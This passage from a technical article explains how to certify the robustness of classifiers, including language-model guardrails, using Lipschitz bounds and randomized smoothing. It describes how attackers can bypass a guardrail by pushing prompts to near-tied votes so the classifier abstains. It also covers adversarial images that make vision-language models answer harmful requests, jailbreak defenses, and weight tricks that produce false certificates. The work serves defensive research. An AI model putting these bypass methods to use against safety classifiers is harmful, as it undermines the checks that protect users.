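| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the same perturbation changes each by about two-thirds of a step. If the values have a typical size of 0.5, the photograph has a norm of about 28, so the certificate bounds C at about 200. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a norm of about 194, so a radius of 1 gives about the same bound.

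Training for a larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, it fell from 57.0% to 41.0% when the training radius rose from 36/255 to 1. A similar trade-off appears between networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters to 256 million raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

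More data helped the larger networks. Hu and colleagues blame overfitting for the losses in certified accuracy as LipNeXt grows, and they added images from a generative model to reach the CIFAR-10 figures in the table. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

Increasing network size alone has brought uneven gains in certified accuracy. On ImageNet at radius 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, it scored only half a percentage point higher than an 86-million-parameter network trained on extra generated images. In tests on 400 ImageNet categories, quadrupling layer width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while increasing the number of layers from 32 to 128 raised it only from 26.2%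 to 26.8%.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) lists Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the state of the art for certifying labels against Euclidean perturbations.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Most guardrail classifiers use language models, whose core operation is attention. An attention layer first transforms the tokens' vectors with trained matrices. For each token, it then computes the dot product of that token's transformed vector with every token's transformed vector. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the transformed vectors. The input therefore affects both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

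Three tokens are enough to show the problem. Let their vectors be the single numbers t, a and −a, and let every trained matrix be 1. At t = 0 all the dot products for the first token are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If t changes slightly, the output changes at a rate of

(1 + 2a²)/3

This is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no L works for all inputs.

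The square arises because a small change in t changes the dot products in proportion to a, and the average then multiplies the resulting change in the weights by a again. Softmax is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in all the usual norms. Layer normalization, another standard component, divides a token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can stretch distances without limit when the entries are nearly equal.

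Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré, in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that this constant grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. Luo and colleagues give the full formula alongside an older bound that grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, a total input size of at most 10 and matrix norms of 1, the older bound is about 2 million and the newer one about 3,500. Even 3,500 is too large for a deep network, because the layers' constants multiply and each layer would shrink the certified distance by a factor of about that size. Havens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, obtained useful certificates for image transformers with standard attention by bounding the attention's sensitivity around each input more precisely.

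Other researchers replace the dot product. One substitute is the negative squared distance between two transformed vectors, which makes attention Lipschitz, but its Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens. *CertViT* (2023) found that this bound is inherently high and simply forcing it down leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), transformers made only of Lipschitz parts did no better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Lipschitz residual networks of the same configuration.

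A more drastic change is to stop the attention weights from depending on the input. Menon et al. (2025), in *LipShiFT*, replace attention with shifts of some channels and report the best certified robustness among transformer-based designs at the time. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses random attention masks that don't depend on the data. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so a given margin certifies half the distance it would in a 1-Lipschitz network.

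Furuya and colleagues keep weights that depend on the input, but their layer subtracts a small multiple of the weighted average from the token's vector. This is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, whose slope never decreases along any line. If the step is short enough, it can't move two points farther apart, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in that token. The longest permitted step depends on how large the other tokens' vectors can be, so the guarantee covers only bounded inputs. It also assumes that the other tokens stay fixed. If they change, the layer's Lipschitz constant is still finite, but not necessarily 1. Rewording a prompt can change all the tokens, so a certificate would need that second constant too. The paper proves that such networks can approximate a broad class of functions, but it doesn't test certified accuracy.

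According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), there is no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Extending a certificate for a language-model guardrail from the last hidden state back to the word embeddings requires a bound on every attention layer in between.

### Certificates for typing errors

The proof of the certificate needs only a distance between inputs and a limit on how much the score changes per unit of that distance, so the inputs don't have to be vectors. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the Levenshtein distance, which is edit distance counted in characters. If the score changes by at most L per edit, a margin of M certifies M/L edits. A certificate of 1.7 edits rules out a flip after one edit but not after two.

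The classifier is convolutional. Each output of a convolution depends on a short window of neighboring characters, so one edit affects only the few windows that contain it. An inserted character also shifts everything after it, but edit distance counts that as a single insertion. The inner layers hold sequences of vectors instead of characters, so the method uses a variant of edit distance for vectors to carry the bound through them. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that training divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which makes the whole classifier 1-Lipschitz.

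On AG-News, a set of short news stories sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified that the classifier would still label 38.80% of texts correctly after any one edit, and 13.93% after any two. Their method runs the classifier once per text and is about ten thousand times faster than earlier methods.

So for most texts, the method could not certify the correct label against two typing errors. Some of these labels may still be robust, because using a global Lipschitz constant means treating every edit as if it did as much damage as the worst edit to any text. The percentages are for a topic classifier without attention, so we can infer little from them about what a guardrail built on a language model would achieve.

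### Errors in the certifier

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Tobler and colleagues found several flaws in the original GloRo certifier. To exploit one, they took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the labels unchanged, but the program computed a Lipschitz constant much smaller than the true one. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits as correctly labeled and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified digits, the researchers found a perturbation within that radius that changed the label.

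Another flaw affected inputs whose scores were all equal. These inputs lie on the decision boundary, where the condition number is infinite, yet the program certified them at every radius.

A subtler problem comes from power iteration, a standard way to estimate a matrix norm. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix (and its transpose) and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector stretches by more than the norm, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low and a certificate that is too large. For diag(3, 1), starting from a vector with equal entries, the first estimate is 2.24 instead of 3, which would inflate the certificate by a third. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its transpose. For the same matrix, its first estimates are 3.16 and 3.009, so stopping early only makes the certificate smaller.

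Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and checked its code in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The proof assumes that the classifier also computes exactly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), by one of the same researchers, shows that this assumption can fail. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant because rounding makes its scores change in jumps, as labels do.

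In ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates from 32-bit arithmetic only at radii of about two-millionths or less, and none for unmodified test images at the standard radii. An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value leaving the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. With exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same. But 32-bit numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the scores. The network still labeled 98.33% of test digits correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. A search disproved 24 of these certificates. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, it disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them.

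To remedy this, Murray requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input within the radius ε. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved and still took only milliseconds per input. It certified slightly fewer images on most of the networks tested and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, though extra measurements before deployment recovered most of that loss.

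*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that LipNeXt's constant also depends on arithmetic precision, since the network trains in bfloat16. If rounding left each of 32 blocks with a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network would rise by about 3%, and certificates computed with L = 1 would be about 3% too large.

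## Certifying the distance with randomized smoothing

Lipschitz certificates require a network whose scores provably change slowly as the input changes, and standard transformers don't have that property. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, called the base classifier, because it certifies a new one built from it, called the smoothed classifier. To get the smoothed classifier's label for an input, the evaluator adds random noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and takes the label with the most votes. Inputs that are close together produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies, so each label's share of the votes changes gradually even where the base classifier's label flips abruptly.

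Earlier papers had proposed randomized smoothing with weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee with the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone.

### From votes to a radius

For a yes-or-no decision, the evaluator chooses a noise scale σ and a permitted error probability α, often 0.1%. The procedure then has four steps:

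1. Make a few noisy copies of the input, such as 100, by adding an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every entry. Take the base classifier's most common label as the candidate.
2. Make a much larger, fresh set of n noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p, the true probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The bound may exceed p with a probability of at most α.
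4. If the lower bound is above one-half, report the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the lower bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A lower bound of 0.84 certifies a distance of about σ, and a bound of 0.977 certifies about 2σ. Step 2 needs fresh copies because the first vote's winner may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate p.

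With several classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the remaining probability, and this reduces the formula back to σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

### Why the formula works

Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label harmful. The smoothed classifier's boundary lies where p(x) = 1/2, so Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a score with a threshold of zero, and a Lipschitz constant for it gives a certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that 1/σ is such a constant. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by 1/σ gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).

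The proof first takes σ = 1 and moves the input in some direction. The slope of p in that direction is an average over all noisy copies. A copy labeled harmful contributes the component of its noise in that direction, and a copy labeled harmless contributes zero. For a given p, the average is largest when the harmful copies are those whose noise points farthest in the chosen direction. In any other arrangement, swapping the labels of a harmful copy and a harmless copy with a larger component would raise the average.

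In this extreme case, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. The slope of p is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The two slopes cancel under the chain rule, so Φ⁻¹(p(x)) never changes faster than the input moves. With a noise scale of σ, all distances scale by a factor of σ, so the maximum rate of change becomes 1/σ.

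Transforming p by Φ⁻¹ is essential. Salman and colleagues also prove that p itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.80/σ. But p can exceed one-half by at most one-half, so this constant never certifies a distance of more than about 0.63σ, however one-sided the vote. A score that passes through a sigmoid is also bounded, which limits the distance it can certify in the same way.

Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius differently, and a flat boundary is the worst case in their proof too. They also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a base classifier with a flat boundary at a distance of exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) produces the same p, and its label flips just beyond that distance.

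The theorem holds for any base classifier, even one that gives random answers, and its formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, as large as the photograph's own, while the certified distances are around 1. Most of this noise is nearly at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary, so a classifier can keep its label under noise that is much longer than the perturbations it has to withstand.

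### The limit that sampling sets

At (3, 4) in the running example, the boundary is 4 units away. With σ = 1, a noisy copy crosses it only if the noise moves the input more than 4 units toward the boundary. So p = Φ(4) ≈ 0.99997, and the certified radius is 4, the true distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels and the exact p always gives the exact distance.

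For a neural network, the evaluator can only estimate p. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), because a label with exactly that probability would still win every vote with probability α. This caps the radius at σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.1% and σ = 1, the caps are:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 |
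| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 |

The same caps apply to a classifier that labels every input harmful, even though its boundary distance is infinite. Certifying the full 4 units would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. In the running example, about 3 in 100,000 copies land beyond the boundary, and with three dissenting votes out of 100,000, the certificate falls to about 3.65.

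More noise can increase the certified distance. With σ = 4, p is only Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, but 1,000 copies typically certify about 3.4 units and 100,000 about 3.94. A linear classifier tolerates any amount of noise, but enough noise hides whatever a neural network needs to recognize.

Noise with σ = 1 is too large for the input (1, 0.6), which is only 0.08 units from the boundary. It splits the vote 53% to 47%, so with 1,000 noisy copies the procedure usually abstains. With 100,000 copies it certifies a radius of about 0.07. With σ = 0.08, 1,000 copies are enough to certify the same radius. But the evaluator can't pick the best σ for each input, because the theorem assumes that every input gets the same noise.

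### Accuracy and cost on images

A network trained only on clean images labels noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise during training. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Larger radii needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Salman and colleagues improved these results by training on attacked images. They chose perturbations that lower the correct label's average probability over many noisy copies of each image, so the attack targets the smoothed classifier. With the same certification procedure, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks only the base classifier, produced noticeably worse certificates.

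Lipschitz networks still certify a smaller share of images than these 2019 results. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, while Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a 500-image sample. On CIFAR-10 with extra training data, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, while Salman and colleagues certified 63% at the larger radius of 0.5.

Randomized smoothing takes much more computation than LipNeXt, which certifies an image in one run. Cohen and colleagues ran their network on 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds. Labeling an image without computing a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, labeling took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

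An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied. This can work even within the certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the right label has a majority, which may be tiny. The operator of a guardrail therefore has to decide how to handle prompts on which the classifier abstains. If the system lets them through, an attacker can bypass the guardrail without flipping the label.

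### A fragile model with a large certificate

A small change to the running example makes the two classifiers differ. Suppose the base classifier labels inputs as before, except that it labels every input in a thin slab parallel to the boundary as harmless. The slab lies between 0.1 and 0.101 units from (3, 4) on the way to the boundary. A perturbation of just over 0.1 is now enough to flip the label, so the base classifier's condition number at (3, 4) rises from 1.25 to 5/0.1 = 50.

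With σ = 1, only about 0.04% of the noisy copies land in the slab, so p falls from 0.99997 to 0.99957 and the exact certificate falls from 4 to about 3.33. A typical run with 100,000 copies has about 43 dissenting votes and certifies a distance of about 3.2. The certificate is more than thirty times the base classifier's boundary distance.

Both numbers are correct because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which has no slab. Even for an input inside the original classifier's slab, more than 99.9% of noisy copies land outside it and are labeled harmful. The smoothed classifier's boundary is 4.00 units from (3, 4). The certificate is lower because the evaluator knows how many noisy copies get a different label, but not where those copies lie. A flat boundary 3.33 units away would produce the same count.

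An operator who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save computation therefore has no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the smoothed classifier makes the actual decisions, which takes many runs per input. Smoothing also removes the slab whether or not the inputs in it are harmless, so it can remove correct exceptions along with errors.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, use this insensitivity to rare exceptions for a different purpose. They measure an input's persistence, the largest noise scale up to which at least a chosen share of its noisy copies, such as 70%, keep the label. At (3, 4), adding the slab reduces the boundary distance from 4 to 0.1 but leaves the persistence at about 7.6. In their experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, adversarial images had much lower persistence than natural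 ones. Persistence describes an input's wider surroundings, so it can't replace the boundary distance when an attacker is looking for the slab.

### Harmful answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use smoothing against this attack. They add noise to the image, leave the prompt unchanged, and use a second language model to label each answer as harmful or not. Together, the two models form a two-label base classifier, so the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p) applies to changes in the image.

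The judge makes mistakes, so its count of harmless answers is not the true count. Seferis and colleagues assume that it errs at the same rate ε, below 50%, on harmful and harmless answers. If a share p of the answers is harmless, the judge then calls a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε of them harmless. Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

When q is above one-half, the errors only move the vote towards a tie, so p is at least as large as q. The evaluator can therefore safely use q without knowing ε.

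This depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of the harmful ones. If 60% of the answers are harmful, the judge mislabels only 18% of all answers, but it labels 58% of them harmless. With enough copies, the procedure would then certify the label "harmless" even though most answers are harmful. Without symmetric errors, the certificate still holds for the judge's verdicts, but not for whether the answers are harmful.

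Seferis and colleagues tested the open model LLaVA 1.6 on a published set of harmful prompts, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. With 100 noisy copies, the radius was about 60% of that with 1,000 copies and half of that with 10,000. The sampling caps for these three sample sizes are 0.75, 1.23 and 1.60, which have nearly the same ratios, so the number of copies probably limited the radius more than the model did. The procedure certified nothing for at least one prompt, because most answers were harmful.

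On four A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer, because the processors handled them in parallel. A busy service that already fills its processors with other users' requests would gain less from running copies in parallel.

At one point the paper applies the radius to the original model, but the slab example is a counterexample. The smoothed system outputs a verdict instead of an answer, so the operator needs a rule for how to respond, such as refusing the request whenever most of the answers are harmful. The certificate assumes a fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the prompt.

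### Deleting words at random

Normally distributed noise can't be added to words, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened texts. The certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions of words, even though the noise only deletes them.

Suppose the noise deletes each word with 90% probability and an attacker inserts one word. In 90% of the samples, the inserted word is deleted and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the winning label keeps at least 90% of its share of the vote. After six insertions it keeps at least 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of that share, but after seven the bound falls to 48%, which no longer guarantees a majority. A substitution has the same effect when the vote is nearly unanimous, because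 the altered word has to be deleted from the sample.

The deletion rate thus limits the certificate, however good the classifier is. With two labels, a rate of 50% certifies no insertions or substitutions. The maximum is one at a rate of 70%, six at 90%, thirteen at 95% and sixty-eight at 99%. But higher rates leave the classifier with less of the prompt. At a rate of 90%, the eight-word prompt "Explain how not to start a forest fire" has a 43% chance of being deleted entirely.

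Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with the length of the text. A variable rate complicates the proof, because an insertion or deletion then also changes the noise. Their certificates account for this by checking every combination of edit types up to the certified number. The variant AdaptDel+ also tunes the number of remaining words for each range of text lengths. The table compares it with a fixed rate of 90%, counting the certified radius of a mislabeled text as zero:

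| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy, fixed rate | Mean certified edits, fixed rate | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Mean certified edits, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
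| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

On spam and news, the fixed deletion rate already certifies close to its limit of six edits, so only a higher rate could certify more. On reviews, the certificates are much smaller, probably because a few words can decide the rating. The certificates hold with 95% confidence and require 5,000 samples per text. AdaptDel+ took about 2 seconds per text on one A100, with a base classifier far smaller than today's language models.

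Twelve edits, about 5% of an average email, are many more than the one or two typing errors that Abad Rocamora and colleagues could certify with a Lipschitz bound, and a single word edit can change many characters. However, none of the four tasks is about harmful requests, many of which are only a sentence long. For requests that short, smoothing by deletion would either certify few edits or leave the classifier too few words to judge.

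### Masking tokens and replacing words

Masking hides tokens from the model but keeps their positions. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask random tokens in the user's prompt, leave the operator's instructions visible, and decide whether to refuse by a vote over a language model's outputs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to handle the masked prompts. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified distance of 14.6 token edits against one attack.

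Their proof doesn't support this figure. Let ρ be the probability that no edited token remains visible. In the worst case, the attacker controls every vote in which at least one edited token is visible. The winner can then lose up to 1 − ρ of the votes and the other label can gain as many, so the winner's lead has to exceed 2 − 2ρ. The proof derives this condition, but the theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ.

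If the model sees 70% of the tokens, a single edited token appears in 70% of the samples, so ρ = 0.3. The lead would have to exceed 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1, so the correct condition cannot certify even one edit. Keeping 30% of the tokens can certify one edit, whereas the paper reports an average of 22.5. Keeping 10% can certify about six, but the model then scores 34% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% when it sees 70% of the tokens.

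The certification used 100,000 samples per prompt and about 450 GPU-hours in total. Cheng and colleagues also found that masking lowered the success rate of one gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it applies only to the attack they tested.

Replacing words with synonyms keeps a text more readable than leaving gaps. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first ask a language model to drop unimportant words, then replace random words with synonyms. They discard variants whose meaning has drifted and take a vote among the model's answers to the rest. The method needs only those answers, so they could use it on ChatGPT-3.5. With 1,000 samples per text and 95% confidence, they report average radii of 1.58 words for sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for math problems.

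These radii depend on an assumed factor between 0 and 1 that describes how stable the model's answers are under the replacements. The proof also assumes that an attacker's edit has no effect once the procedure replaces the edited word. This is true if the replacement is a blank mask, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "bomb" to "cake", the procedure might replace "bomb" with "explosive" in the original and "cake" with "pastry" in the altered text, so the two samples would still differ.

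Dropping unimportant words causes another problem. Wang and colleagues compute the radius for the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text. A single edit to the full text could change which words the language model keeps, and so alter several words of the shortened text.

Adding noise to the word embeddings avoids these difficulties, since the original theorem applies to vectors. But Huang and colleagues point out that such certificates typically cover no word edits at all. They don't cover insertions or deletions, and covering even one substitution takes strong noise. Suppose the nearest other word is 1 unit away and 95% of the votes agree. Covering a substitution of that word requires σ ≥ 0.61. With 4,096 entries per word, the classifier would then have to work on words that the noise has typically moved about 39 units, or 39 times the distance to their nearest neighbor. Seferis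 and colleagues consider finding a suitable kind of noise for prompts an open problem.

### Exact distance, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing compared

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the main ways of certifying a classifier. They note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but work with fewer network designs and often certify smaller distances. Smoothing works with almost any model because it changes only what happens before the input and after the output. The table adds the exact distance, and its last two rows use the running example at (3, 4), with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies for smoothing:

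| | Exact distance | Lipschitz bound | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | The classifier itself | The classifier itself | Only the smoothed classifier |
| Access needed | Weights | Weights, and usually control over design and training | Labels of noisy inputs, and usually training on noise |
| Certainty | Proof, if the arithmetic is exact | Proof, if the arithmetic is exact | A small chance of error for each input, such as 0.1% |
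| Cost per input | One formula for a linear score, impractical for most large networks | About one run | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of runs |
| Tightness | Exact | Exact for a linear score, often far too small for deep networks | Exact for a linear classifier if p is known, otherwise limited by sampling |
| Suitability for text | Requires checking every edited prompt | One or two typing errors in a convolutional classifier | Several word edits in long texts, few in short ones |
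| Distance at (3, 4) | 4 | 4, or 0.89 if the score is cubed | About 3.65 |
| Distance with the slab | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | About 3.2, for the smoothed classifier |

The chance of error matters more when an operator certifies many inputs. At α = 0.1%, on average up to a thousand in a million certificates could be wrong. Lowering α to one in a million only slightly reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

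When a guardrail applies a linear score to one hidden state, a single formula gives the exact distance in hidden-state space, so smoothing that state would only add computation and sampling error. Smoothing is useful when the evaluator wants a guarantee for changes to the prompt or image, because it treats all the layers between the input and that hidden state as part of the base classifier and needs no bound on any of them.

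## Bounding the share of fragile inputs

A certificate covers one input, but the operator of a guardrail also needs to know what share of inputs are fragile, for instance those with a condition number above 1,000. If the inputs follow a simple enough distribution, geometry gives a proved upper limit on that share. For real traffic, the operator has to estimate the share from a test set.

### Fragile inputs lie in a thin layer

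If inputs to the running example, F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, are drawn at random from the disk of radius 1 around p = (1, 0), at most 1.2% of them have C_p(x) = ‖x − p‖/Δ(x) above 100. Such an input's distance to the boundary, Δ(x), is less than a hundredth of ‖x − p‖. Since ‖x − p‖ is at most 1 in the disk, these inputs all lie in a strip that extends 0.01 units to either side of the boundary. The boundary crosses the disk along a segment about 1.83 units long, so the strip covers about 0.037 of the disk's area of π, or 1.2%. The true share is 0.74%, because an input close to p must be much closer to the boundary than 0.01 for C_p to exceed 100.

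For a general threshold t, the strip is 1/t wide on each side and the bound is about 1.17/t, so raising t tenfold cuts the bound to a tenth. Mathematicians call such a strip a tube. In more dimensions, the volume of a thin tube depends mainly on how much boundary surface lies inside the ball of inputs, and less on how sharply the surface curves.

### Random problems and random changes

Numerical analysts developed this argument for equations. Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz recount its history in *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem is difficult*. In 1988, Demmel proposed choosing a measure of difficulty and a probability distribution over problems, then computing how the difficulty is distributed. He used the condition number as his measure. Smale and Renegar had already expressed similar probabilities as volumes. For problems with real numbers, Demmel relied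 on an unpublished theorem by Ocneanu about the volume of tubes. Later researchers could not find the theorem, so Bürgisser and colleagues proved a replacement.

An average over random problems may not represent the problems people actually solve. Spielman and Teng therefore proposed smoothed analysis, which averages over small random changes to the worst possible input. Worst-case analysis of a classifier always gives an infinite condition number, because some inputs lie on the decision boundary. Smoothed analysis instead bounds the probability that any given input is still fragile after a small random change.

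Cucker, Malajovich and colleagues (2009), in *A Numerical Algorithm for Zero Counting. II*, quote a simple form of the result. Suppose each input consists of p + 1 numbers, all ill-posed inputs satisfy one polynomial equation of degree d, and the random changes have a relative size of up to about σ. The probability that the condition number is at least t is then at most

13dp/(σt)

provided t is at least (2d + 1)p/σ. A 10 × 10 matrix has 100 entries, and it is singular when its determinant, a polynomial of degree 10, is zero. So d = 10 and p = 99. After random changes of up to 10%, the condition number exceeds 100 million with a probability of at most 0.13%, even if the original matrix was singular.

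This bound grows without limit as σ shrinks, even when the starting input is far from any ill-posed one. *On local analysis* (2019) avoids the problem by including the starting input's condition number in the bound. For tiny changes, its bound on the expected logarithm of the condition number is the logarithm of the starting input's condition number plus a constant.

### A tail bound for neural networks

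A neural network's boundary is rarely the solution of a polynomial equation. Lezeau and Lotz instead use the fact that the sigmoid's slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is a polynomial in the sigmoid's own value. Functions built from such relations are called Pfaffian. They include tanh and the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, which many language models use, but not ReLU, which has a kink.

Khovanskii proved an explicit limit on the number of isolated solutions that n Pfaffian equations in n unknowns can have. Lezeau and Lotz use this limit to bound how many times a straight line can cross the boundary and at how many points the boundary can be perpendicular to a given direction. For a circle, both numbers are 2. The first bound limits the boundary's area, and the second limits how much it curves.

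Their theorem for sigmoid and tanh networks assumes that the difference between any two class scores has a nonzero slope wherever it is zero, as in the definition of C. The inputs must be uniform in a ball around p, or normally distributed around p with the same spread in every direction. For n input dimensions, ℓ hidden layers, h hidden units in total and m classes, the share of inputs with C_p above t is at most

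(m(m − 1)/2) · (2^(h(h−1)/2)/ℓ) · Bʰ · [(1 + (2ℓ + 1)/t)ⁿ − (1 + 1/t)ⁿ]

where B = 1 + (n − 1)(2ℓ − 1) + 2ℓ·min(n, h). The first factor is the number of pairs of classes that could tie. For large t the square bracket is close to 2ℓn/t, so the bound is a constant divided by t, written O(1/t).

The bound is the same for every center and every radius, because the limits on crossings and directions don't depend on scale. It therefore also holds for normally distributed inputs. Drawing a radius from a suitable distribution and then a uniform point in the ball of that radius produces exactly a normal distribution.

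Since p can be any input, the theorem is also a smoothed analysis. But C_p measures an input's size by its distance from p, so an evaluator who wants to bound the ordinary C has to adjust t. If the random changes are uniform in a ball whose radius is 10% of ‖p‖, every altered input has size at most 1.1‖p‖, which is 11 times the radius. Replacing t with t/11 in the formula then gives a bound on the share of altered inputs with C above t.

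The constant includes the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2), which is about 35 trillion for 10 hidden units and has 1,491 digits for 100. This factor comes from Khovanskii's theorem, and Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, consider it likely to be far from optimal. For one function built from two nested exponentials, the theorem gives a bound of 64 zeros, but the function has only 3. They also prove that some functions built from a chain of s others have at least 2ˢ zeros, so any bound that holds for all Pfaffian functions must grow at least exponentially with s. A much better bound for networks has to use their particular structure.

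### One hidden layer

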